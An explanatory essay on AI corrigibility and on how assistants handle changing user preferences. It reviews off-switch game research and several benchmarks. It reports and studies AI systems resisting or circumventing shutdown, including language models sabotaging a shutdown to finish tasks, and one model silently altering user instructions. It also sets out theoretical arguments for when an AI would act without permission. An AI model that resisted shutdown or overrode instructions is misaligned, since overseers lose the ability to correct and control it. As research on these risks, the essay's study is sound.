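In the last row, the assistant is sure that the user won't be worse off with the booking. If she always judges correctly, it neither gains nor loses by asking. If she might refuse by mistake, it does better to book without asking.

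Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if those interruptions came at random. The first term has to outweigh it, which requires both real doubt in the robot and a person whose decisions follow what is good for them. A car driving a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, because its goal of driving safely to the school is certain and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so. The researchers think it would be irresponsible for such a car to show the child a big red off switch.

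Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as doubtful as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty, the person got the most value when that uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A tea assistant that was as unsure after a year as on the first day would be easy to correct, but it would still have to ask whether the user wanted sugar.

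### Why the guarantee fails

Neth has two objections to the claim that an uncertain machine will always defer. One is that the machine may not value learning. The usual argument that it should relies on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

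Designers might have good reasons to build an assistant that departs from standard Bayesian decision theory. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. One that uses ranges of probabilities, because it lacks the data for exact ones, can also prefer not to know. Exact Bayesian updating can take an impractical amount of computation, and a sophisticated assistant might reasonably doubt that it will always update correctly. An assistant with that doubt should sometimes turn down free information.

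Neth's other objection is that people send misleading signals because they mishear questions, lie or deceive themselves about what they want. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to the user. Booking it without asking has an expected value of 40, and proposing it to a user who always answers correctly has an expected value of 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth could construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant more confident that the hotel is worth booking.

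An assistant may also be willing to ask a user without being willing to defer to her. If the user in this example is wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel even if she said no.

That could be sensible if the assistant's prior is sound, since a refusal from someone who almost certainly wants the hotel may well be a mistake. But the off-switch game was attractive partly because designers would not have to get the machine's goal exactly right. If people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. The danger is greater when the action is permanent. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough that people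 would approve, it might not ask first.

Benavoli and colleagues respond to several such objections. They simulated a robot that learned from 30 noisy preferences and then had to act, do nothing or defer. Across 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Robots that used rough approximations of Bayesian updating sometimes deferred, and they differed little from one another. An assistant can therefore benefit from tracking its uncertainty even if it can't calculate it exactly. This doesn't restore the guarantee, though, because when people make mistakes, Benavoli and colleagues prove only that uncertainty is necessary for deference. Whether the robot defers still depends on how uncertain it is and how reliable it estimates the person to be.

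They also show that a robot with no doubt never defers if there is any penalty for messages, even when the person is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalize messages. This advice is awkward for a tea assistant, because the penalty for asking is what stops it from pestering the user every morning.

### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

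The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to work only on 1.0 or only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which.

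| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the user's computer, the average payoff is 7/4, and no other policy does as well. In this example, an assistant that fully shares a perfectly rational user's goal should sometimes act without her permission.

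Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can even make the best assistant defer less often. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, the user can make every decision with no loss. For example, a user who asked for one sugar may not know that the oat milk is already sweetened. If the assistant asks "This milk is sweetened. Do you still want one sugar?" instead of "Shall I add the sugar?", the user can take that into account.

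### An assistant that has finished learning

A person can also become less useful to a robot as a source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only evidence about the goal. A robot with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, learn about the goal from those sources, and only then decide what to do.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a general objection. Suppose a machine thinks people have one of three goals. It starts pursuing the first, and they try to switch it off. The machine concludes that the first goal was wrong, but it doesn't know which of the other two is right. The people do, so letting them switch it off and carry on themselves may be better than guessing.

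However, the machine can also resist correction, keep studying people until it identifies the right goal, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color, so it has a reason to ask. But it is certain that it should make paperclips, so once it learns the color, it has no further reason to consider people's opinions.

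Russell replied that this machine is certain of a terrible goal only because its designers gave every reasonable goal a probability of zero. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action that people might object to, so a machine that wasn't sure observing was harmless would have to ask about that too. If its final idea of human preferences were wrong by only 0.1 percent, people would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

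Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people could safely trust, but that machine still wouldn't let them switch it off.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. If its learning reliably leads close to the truth, its later refusals may do little harm. If a mistake is built into how it learns, it will stop accepting correction while the mistake is still there. Uncertainty protects people only from the gaps a machine can detect in its own knowledge.

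This problem is milder for a tea assistant that allows for changing tastes, because it never finishes learning what the user likes. An assistant that assumes tastes almost never change could stop responding to corrections much sooner.

### A prior that no evidence can repair

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can make a machine unwilling to be corrected. In its example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person prefers. There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

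A machine with the error always takes the risky action, because both of those numbers are greater than 1. If the person tells it to stop, it can correctly infer their preference from the instruction, but it will still multiply that preference by the wrong sign. In 5 percent of cases, the machine has the error and the person would lose 50, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person should expect to lose overall.

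Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey. Carey therefore compares this machine with one that its programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and then shut the machine down. This yields 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it has the error, for an average of 0.9. The shutdown mechanism protects the person even when the rest of the machine's reasoning is wrong.

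Hard-coding also has a weakness, because the faulty machine will avoid the situation where the command works if it can. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried making the reward for shutting down equal to the expected reward for continuing, but the machine would still avoid the button for even a tiny benefit. Carey still thinks it is safer to rely on one small component that programmers can verify than on a complete model of human preferences that has to be free of errors.

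Milli and colleagues' check for missing features can catch some mistakes in the model, but a shutdown mechanism is most useful for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

### Wanting to be corrected

In these models, the machine accepts correction only when doing so helps it pursue another goal. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) instead describes a corrigible system as one that helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Christiano argues that it should turn off when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants then. It doesn't need to conclude that its plan was bad or calculate that shutting down has the highest expected value.

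This requires much less knowledge of the person. If someone puts a hand over their cup, an assistant can tell they want it to stop pouring, even if it doesn't know how they like their tea. Christiano thinks even a fairly crude model could predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button and don't want it to deceive them.

Christiano considers corrigibility fragile when a machine accepts correction only as a means to an end. If the machine's idea of a person's long-term values differs slightly from what the person would conclude on reflection, the machine and the person can become adversaries. A system whose goal is to stay correctable has a reason to reduce such differences. Even if it misunderstands many of the person's preferences, it can infer that they would want it to understand them better. In Christiano's comparison, a machine that needs exactly the right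 values is like a person on a balance beam, while a system that aims to stay correctable is like a person walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't take them off course.

Christiano presents this as an informal argument and doesn't expect it to convince everyone. A system would probably have to learn to be corrigible, and learned behavior can fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worries that a system that seems corrigible might behave very differently once it becomes more intelligent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it as plausible that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown.

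Christiano's approach lets some beliefs be more provisional than others. The assistant can be unsure whether the user wants one sugar or two, yet very sure that the user wants to be able to stop it. If it treated "stop" only as evidence about sugar, a strong enough prior belief could outweigh the instruction.

### Preferences that people can't rank

Benavoli and colleagues (2025) keep the mathematics of assistance games but change what the assistant assumes about people. A user who would enjoy a second sugar but also wants to eat less sugar may answer differently from day to day if they have to choose. An assistant can mistake this for poor judgment.

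This matters because an assistant has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. The assistant in the first hotel example could tolerate an error rate of only 31 percent, so it would stop asking if the user seemed to choose wrongly half the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty would always avoid supervision by a rational person whom it had forced to choose in this way.

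One proposal is to let people say that they can't rank two options, and to have the assistant learn several utilities for each person instead of one. The assistant then prefers one action to another only if the first is clearly better on the measures the person cares about. If the person is rational, no other option is clearly better than deferring to them. This doesn't show that deferring is best, because the assistant can't rank some options, but it no longer mistakes a person's inner conflict for bad judgment. Developers usually train chatbots on answers from people who have to choose one response as the better one, so the problem may begin during training.

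The paper also proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. A fixed bonus for obeying them isn't enough. If stopping when told to is worth 10 and each cup of tea is worth 1, an assistant with eleven cups left to make has a reason to ignore the instruction. A larger bonus only increases the number of cups needed to outweigh it. With a lexicographic utility, as the researchers call it, the assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction. It considers the tea only when the options are equal on that point, so no amount of tea can justify ignoring the instruction.

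Absolute priority works best for rules with a clear meaning. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee. A rule to shut down when told is easier to follow, if people have arranged for the system to stop safely. The researchers have not yet worked out how to build such priorities into a practical system.

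### Stopping an everyday assistant

Few home assistants will have a chance to disable their own off switch, but they can still act before the user has time to object. The lesson of the off-switch game for them is to propose any action the user can't undo, such as sending an email, before taking it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats shutdown as a request that people can make in various ways, not only by pressing a button, and says that the right response may depend on the circumstances. For example, an assistant that hears "stop" while holding a boiling kettle should first put the kettle down safely. It can then ask whether the user wanted it to stop for good or only to leave out the sugar.

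The mathematical guarantees don't carry over so well to today's language models. They concern agents that maximize expected utility, and as Neth points out, nothing in the models' design obviously makes them behave that way. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a series of tasks after a warning that they would be shut down partway. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their highest-priority instructions.

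Developers therefore shouldn't rely on an assistant's doubts about how much sugar a user wants to ensure that it stops when told. They can train it to accept correction and also put the stop button in software that the model doesn't control. Then a user who sees that the assistant is about to add a second spoonful can stop it, even if it is certain they want two.

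## How well do current assistants handle changing preferences?

Current assistants are good at following a preference that the user has stated clearly and never contradicted. They do much worse once the user hints that something has changed, because they usually keep following the old preference. The most direct test of this is *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das et al., 2026), a study carried out largely at Meta.

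### What people want the assistant to do

Dey and colleagues sort preferences into three states based on the assistant's evidence. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it. It is uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous. It is revised if newer evidence has superseded what the user said, but the user hasn't said what they want instead. Suppose a user has always asked for one sugar. If they remark that their tea has seemed a bit dull lately, the preference becomes uncertain. If they say that one sugar no longer does anything for them, it is revised, although the assistant doesn't know whether they want two sugars or honey.

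The assistant can respond in five ways: act on the preference, ask an open question, confirm that the old preference still holds, hedge by offering several options, or update by openly dropping the old preference. In one of the study's conversations, a fictional university employee usually books three-star hotels. When she plans a cricket weekend, the assistant should suggest three-star hotels without asking. When she says of a reunion that they "might push the boat out a bit", it should check whether three stars is still right. By the next session she prefers four stars, so a plan based on three-star prices is out of date.

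To find out what people prefer, the researchers showed 500 such dialogues in five languages to fifteen annotators, three per dialogue. The annotators chose among replies that language models had written to follow different strategies.

| State of the preference | Chose act | Chose ask | Chose confirm | Chose hedge | Chose update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
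| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

People overwhelmingly wanted the assistant to act on an established preference and rarely wanted it to act on a doubtful one, but they agreed much less about what it should do instead. The researchers therefore counted asking, confirming or hedging as suitable when a preference was uncertain. When a preference had been revised, they also counted updating it as suitable.

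The annotators chose on behalf of fictional users, so they didn't have to answer the assistant's questions themselves. A user who is asked about sugar every morning may like these questions less than the annotators did.

### What the models did

The researchers then tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open models. The test had 250 fictional users and 25,006 turns of conversation. At each turn, a model either wrote its own reply or picked one from a list of four, two of which were suitable. A panel of language models classified each written reply by its main strategy.

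| State of the preference | Wrote a suitable reply | Picked a suitable reply from the list | Mainly acted on the preference when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 83% | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 37% | 82% | 59% |
| Revised | 48% | 84% | 52% |

Picking a suitable answer from the list is easier than writing one, since a random choice would be suitable half the time. If the models recognized a suitable answer on some turns and guessed on the rest, they recognized one on about 65 percent of turns with uncertain preferences and 67 percent of turns with revised preferences. They still wrote suitable answers much less often than they recognized them. For established preferences, adjusting for guessing removes this gap.

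The models could also carry out a suitable strategy, but they had difficulty choosing one. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, the models followed it on 95 percent of turns, and the quality of their replies no longer depended on the state of the preference.

Left to themselves, the assistants acted more often than they used any other main strategy in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and preference state. The exception was Opus 4.7, which asked slightly more often than it acted when a preference had been revised. GPT-5.4 did best overall, replying suitably on 62 percent of turns with uncertain preferences and 68 percent of turns with revised ones.

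Many replies mixed strategies, for example by recommending the usual choice and then asking whether it still appealed. When the researchers gave credit for any suitable element, average scores rose to 49 percent for uncertain preferences and 57 percent for revised ones. Some of these mixed replies may be sensible because they leave the user room to adjust. The study's scoring doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or how easily the user could undo it, so it may count some reasonable actions as failures.

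Dey and colleagues call the share of suitable replies "strategy calibration", but say it measures behavior, not probabilities. A model that confirmed every uncertain preference would score perfectly on those turns, whether it gave the old preference a 5 percent or a 95 percent chance of being right. Their results therefore don't show whether a model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 percent confidence.

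### Prompting and training

The researchers tried five ways to improve the replies without retraining the models: explaining the five strategies to them, giving worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying a summary of the user's preferences, and keeping the best of five generated replies.

None of the five approaches worked consistently. The explanations, examples and reasoning helped somewhat when preferences were uncertain or revised, but they made the models worse at handling established ones. Worked examples, the most effective approach, raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 percent and lowered it for established ones by 3.4 percent. The models had become more cautious about all preferences, including established ones.

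The most revealing failure is that the summary had almost no effect, even though it labelled preferences as established, uncertain or revised and included instructions to use these labels in deciding how confidently to act. Editable summaries can help users correct an assistant's information about them, but the assistant also has to act on that information.

The researchers looked for an explanation inside the four open models. A simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from the numbers a model computes as it reads, with 80.5 percent accuracy compared with 33 percent by chance. Another classifier could predict which strategy the model would use with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the patterns the two classifiers relied on were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the pattern for the preference's state barely changed the replies.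 The models seem to encode that a preference is in doubt without using that information to choose a response, although the researchers can't rule out a connection they didn't find.

They then trained the same four models to make the connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good replies, raised the average share of suitable ones from 48.0 to 55.5 percent. A second method, called Link, also looked at which strategy the model was preparing to use, judging by its internal numbers as it began to write. Its reward was

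reward = (suitability + acceptability + quality)/3 − 0.1 × D.

The first three terms are scores from 0 to 1 for the finished reply. D measures how far the model's probabilities for the five strategies differ from the proportions in which people chose them, and is zero when the two match. When a preference is uncertain, the model does best on D by dividing its probability mainly among asking, confirming and hedging, as people did.

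Link raised the share of suitable replies to 65.5 percent. It also narrowed the gap in acceptability between users like those in training and unfamiliar users from 7.5 to 5.0 percentage points. But the simulated users accepted only 48 percent of the replies on average, up from 43.5 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest of the four models had 12 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much the method would help larger models.

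### Changes the user only implies

Users often mention an event, such as a new job, without mentioning the preference it affects, and the assistant has to infer the change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on such changes in *HorizonBench*. In their example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but doesn't say so.

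The researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 fictional users, with an average of about 4,300 turns per user. Each change of preference followed a life event that the user mentioned. The models were then given five replies that differed only in the preference they served, and had to choose the one that best suited the user now. If the preference had changed, one of the five replies suited the old preference.

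The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the full history. This made the test unusually hard and removed questions with an obvious answer, which helps explain how a model could do worse than chance. More importantly, all 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they also chose the outdated reply more often than if they had picked among the wrong replies at random.

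Two of the newest models scored no higher when they saw only the relevant conversations than when they saw all six months. Search tools lowered every model's accuracy, and a memory system called Mem0 did only as well as the full history. None of these methods could retrieve the new preference from the conversation about the event, because the user hadn't stated it there. When the researchers added one sentence stating the change, the two models' accuracy rose by 11 to 22 percentage points.

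It is debatable how much an assistant should be able to infer about a user's changed preferences from a life event. A new chief executive may well still enjoy Socratic discussion. In the benchmark, a language model invented each event and the preferences it changed, and only one reply counted as correct. A careful assistant might ask the user instead, but the benchmark didn't offer that option.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate preferences related to events they had planned. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5 percent were followed by a large change in several related preferences (two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale). Since most events were not followed by such a change, an assistant that hears about a user's new job with an early start has reason to be a little less sure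 of the user's related preferences, but not to assume they have changed.

### Old preferences that come back

Even after a user has clearly replaced a preference, mentioning the old one can cause an assistant to return to it. In an example from *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a user first prefers visual learning and later switches to reading. Near the end of the conversation, the user notes that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer applies. When asked for the user's latest learning style, the model Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual".

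The researchers studied this in dialogues about meals, music and learning. When the user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen gave it as the current one in 75.5 to 94.5 percent of cases. A reader could have taken some of those mentions to mean that the user had gone back to the old preference. Labeling the mention as historical reduced the error rate to 25.5 percent.

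A stricter test used the same messages in a different order. Moving a statement that was clearly about the past closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. A model that makes this mistake might order two sugars for a user who said, "I used to take two, but I've cut down." GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either order.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain why assistants return outdated information. When 64 earlier values preceded the current one, GPT-4o and several models with around 70 billion parameters sometimes returned an old value, but they were always correct on equally long texts without revisions. Newer models had trouble with more complicated histories. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's failures occurred because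 it reached its output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state.

Tracking a parcel through thousands of dependent moves is much harder than remembering that someone has cut down on sugar. On a simpler test, which revised the constraints on purchasing and scheduling decisions, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Strong models can therefore handle many revisions when the current state isn't too hard to work out.

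When the smaller models answered wrongly, the current preference was usually still present in their internal numbers. On these errors, a classifier applied to Qwen's internal numbers gave the correct value an average probability of 84.8 percent, and the figure for a Llama model was 82.2 percent. The problem seems to lie in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier parts of a text as it writes. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly.

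Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the chance of repeating a value equals the share of attention it receives. Suppose a user has asked for two sugars five times and now asks for one. Even if the latest request gets twice as much attention as each earlier one, the five old requests together get five sevenths of the total, so the model would answer "two" about 71 percent of the time. When the researchers redirected attention toward the current value, they corrected most of the outdated answers in several model families and left nearly all the correct ones unchanged.

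### Preferences in the wrong place

A preference can be up to date and still not apply to a particular request. Someone who likes two sugars may not want the assistant to put two in a guest's tea. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigated why models apply preferences where they don't fit. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored preferences can also lead models to leave out information critical to a decision.

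Jang and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and reasoning versions of two of them. They first asked the models only to label each stored preference as one to apply or suppress. In one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99 percent of the preferences it should suppress. When the researchers asked it to write the reply instead, it scored 9.44 out of 10 for unwanted use of those same preferences.

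A model might wrongly apply a preference for three reasons. It might not detect that the preference doesn't apply, it might detect this but decide to use the preference anyway, or it might decide correctly but not follow its decision. The first is unlikely, because a classifier could still find the right label in the models' internal activations while they were preparing a reply. To separate the other two, the researchers had the models write down their decisions before replying. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the models followed wrong decisions more often than they ignored correct ones.

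The request for a reply seems to change the decision itself. With one set of preferences, Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84 percent of those it should when it only had to label them, but 19 percent when it also had to write an answer. Jang and colleagues measured the shift with a score,

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

The model applies a preference when its score, s, is above zero. Suppose a preference for two sugars scores 3 when the tea is for the user and −1 when it is for a guest. If being asked for a reply adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 1, so the model gives the guest two sugars as well. It can still tell the two situations apart, because the scores still differ by 4.

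The researchers found that telling a model it would have to write an answer moved its scores toward "apply" but left its ability to distinguish the two kinds of preference largely intact. They estimated a fixed correction from separate examples and subtracted it from the scores, which reduced unwanted use of preferences and mostly preserved wanted use.

Writing the decision down first also helped, reducing Gemma's score for unwanted use from 9.44 to 1.83 in the tests described above, though the model made less use of preferences it should have applied. Giving another model, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning budget left its unwanted use almost unchanged, much as extra reasoning had not led models to ask more clarifying questions.

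### Preferences that emerge during a task

Users sometimes form a preference only after the assistant shows them something. A person shopping for running shoes may not have heard of carbon-fiber plates, but may want them once the assistant mentions a pair that has them. *ACCORD* (August 2026) tests how agents handle such cases in 100 shopping and 100 travel-booking tasks.

The benchmark includes four kinds of preference. Some are firm requirements that the user reveals only if asked, and others are flexible. Some are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to explain the problem and find out what the user would accept instead. Others emerge only when the agent mentions a relevant detail. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 playing the user. The table shows the range of the five models' average scores with ordinary prompting.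 A score of 1 means fully satisfied.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Impossible to satisfy | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Emerges during the task | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. In shopping, emerging preferences were by far the hardest for every model. In travel, they were about as hard as impossible preferences. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30 percent of shopping tasks and about 20 percent of travel tasks.

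The number of options probably explains much of the difference between shopping and travel. A travel agent had about 14 candidates for each booking, so it could easily mention the detail that mattered. The shop had more than a million products, and the simulated shopper revealed an emerging preference only if the agent mentioned that feature. The shopping tasks also contained only about 35 emerging preferences, so their very low scores are based on few examples.

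The researchers tried making agents state, before every action, whether they had a doubt to raise with the user. Weaker models asked too many questions. Llama's completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 95.7 to 22.5 percent because it used up the conversation without booking anything. The GPT and Claude models behaved much as before. A model that checks its own doubts will not necessarily notice a preference the user hasn't formed yet. An assistant could help more by describing the options, for example mentioning that there is honey as well as sugar.

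### Memory, recognition or choice

An assistant that serves the wrong tea after a user's preference changes may have forgotten what the user said, failed to notice the change, or understood the change and still chosen the wrong action. These problems need different fixes, since a better memory would help an assistant that forgot but not one that already had the right information and ignored it.

Forgetting is the weakest explanation for the failures in these studies. The models in *HorizonBench* did no better when given only the relevant conversations, and those in the Meta study barely improved when given an accurate summary. Memory still matters when the assistant would otherwise have no record, as with the coding assistants in the *TellOnce* experiments.

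When users only imply what they want, missing the change explains more of the models' errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, which would not have happened if the models had already inferred it. The long warehouse logs were difficult for a similar reason, because the models could report the current state but couldn't reliably work it out from the history.

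When the evidence of a change is in the conversation itself, models mostly seem to recognize the right response but fail to choose it. The models studied by Dey and colleagues recognized suitable replies but didn't write them, and those studied by Jang and colleagues rejected preferences but then used them anyway. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in models that choose an agent's next step. One of them, OpenAI Decisions, answered 99.5 percent of questions about a changed situation correctly but changed its action in only 41 percent of cases. Several models did follow explicit changes to their rules at least 89 percent of the time.

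A classifier's success doesn't prove that a model can use the information the classifier detects, because that information might be present in the model's internal numbers without affecting its decisions. The evidence from behavior is stronger, because the same model answers one question about a conversation correctly and responds wrongly to another. This evidence suggests that developers should train assistants to act on what they recognize, as Link does, and not only give them larger memories.

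In Yang's experiments, a conversation's history often outweighed the user's current instruction. But making assistants less attached to old preferences would not be enough, because some models already put their own judgment ahead of a clear request. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 silently altered 42.8 percent of clear business instructions. An assistant needs to notice when a preference may be out of date without deciding for itself what the user should have instead.

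### How far to trust simulated users

Language models played the users in the three largest of these tests, and their instructions affected how hard the tests were. Dey and colleagues told their simulated users to reveal changes through concrete details instead of announcing them. For example, a user who had started reading in the mornings would say only that they had read most of a book before six that morning. Some people talk like this, but others would tell the assistant what had changed. The simulated shoppers in *ACCORD* revealed even less, mentioning an emerging preference only after the agent named the exact feature.

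The simulated users could also be too consistent. The Meta researchers kept a turn only if a language model, playing the user, ranked both suitable replies above both unsuitable ones. Real users are less consistent than that. Human annotators checked 500 of the dialogues and picked a suitable reply from the list 92 percent of the time, so the task made sense to people, but they were judging what would suit someone else.

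These problems affect the scores more than they affect the comparison between recognition and choice. Each model saw the same artificial conversation whether it was picking a reply or writing one, so the simulated user's lack of realism can't easily explain why it did so much better at picking. The work by Jang and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues relies less on a simulated user's reactions, though much of it used small models.

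How often assistants reply suitably also depends on how often preferences are uncertain or revised. In the Meta benchmark, 77 percent of the scored turns involved such preferences, and the models' average scores for established, uncertain and revised preferences imply suitable replies on about 51 percent of all turns. If 90 percent of a user's requests involved established preferences and the rest were split evenly between uncertain and revised ones, the same models would reply suitably about 79 percent of the time. Such an assistant could seem reliable for months to someone whose tastes stayed the same, and start giving unsuitable replies only when those tastes changed.
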